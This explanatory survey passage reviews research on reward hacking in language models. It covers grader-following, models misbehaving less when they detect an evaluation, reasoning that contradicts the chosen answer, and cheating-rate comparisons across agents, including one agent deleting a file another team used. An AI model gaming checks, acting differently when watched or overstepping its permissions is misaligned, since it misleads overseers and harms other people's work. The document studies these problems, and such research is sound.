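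Finally, the studies may partly disagree because of how they measure misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues found that the original evaluations sometimes counted open models' gibberish or confusion as misbehaviour, so they switched to a stricter judge. One of their cheating models also misbehaved less when told in its prompt that it was being evaluated. They tested this on only two models and consider the effect uncertain, but if it is real, an evaluation that looks like a test may underestimate misbehaviour.

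### Following the grader

A model that knows many exploits may or may not care what its grader wants. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a particular coding style and the model's developer prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

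Grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when the developer prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points. A model that follows neither preference has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap. The comparison is needed because the documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it.

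For one coding style, Redwood's training raised the gap for GPT-OSS 120b from 33 to 86 points, while Kimi's gap changed far less. The GPT-OSS result suggests that the model learned more than a set of separate tricks. This can still be consistent with the model's limited effort to find exploits, because changing a coding style is easy once the model predicts what the grader will reward, whereas finding a flaw in an unfamiliar environment also takes skill and persistence.

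Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task at any cost. A model like this could be honest throughout training and then stop being honest when the grader changed.

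### When the reward is correct

In the cheating experiments, training wrongly rewarded the model for passing a check whether or not it had done the task. A model that looks for ways to pass new checks is still pursuing something close to what training rewarded, like the Kangaroo agents that punched monkeys for points. Sabotage is different because the coding checks never rewarded it. The wrong reward may have set off the change in behavior, but it doesn't explain why that change included sabotage.

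The IBM researchers call their problem a flawed environment rather than a flawed reward, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the model can edit its own score, because whatever calculates the score is part of the reward function. In another of their environments, models behaved safely when prompts had the formal style of a safety test and unsafely when prompts looked like those of ordinary users. According to IBM Research, the models found this behaviour by chance and were then rewarded for it, so the reward was wrong here too, although the behaviour resembles goal misgeneralization.

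*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. A language model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but the model learned to choose the position. Its written reasoning sometimes supported the correct answer even when it selected A instead, and the change also affected questions unlike those in training. Moving the correct answer to another option shows whether the model learned to choose the answer or its position, just as moving the coin in CoinRun shows whether the agent learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

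Rewarding the intended behaviour can also generalize well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise ordinary training mix at OpenAI. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

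Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the trait data to health conversations and still found less deception and reward hacking in other fields. When they instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations. Hostile prompts were also less effective at getting it to give bad health advice, but it followed prompts asking for helpful advice about as readily as the comparison model did.

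Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on inaccurate medical advice. The model with trait training kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference.

These results come from graded evaluations, and a model that does what its grader rewards could also do well on them. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader would not rule this out, because the model might behave differently when nobody is grading. Applying their test to the model with trait training would show how much its honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

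### Cheating rates in current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agentic tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's published rates with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

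| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both fooling a check and achieving the stated goal by crossing a boundary. As an example of the second, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

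The ranking of developers can change with the test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters using only permitted systems. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1%. Two other OpenAI models did so in 11.4% and 12.6% of attempts, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in these evaluations, but its GPT-6.2 models cheated less in Gray Swan's tests. Both the models and the tasks differed, so the reversal could reflect newer training, the choice of tasks or both. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cheating.

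UK AISI thinks that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating and that capability alone does not explain it. While investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and it similarly suggested that updated training environments were responsible. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. It has since added a misconfigured security task in which a model can succeed only by breaking the rules.
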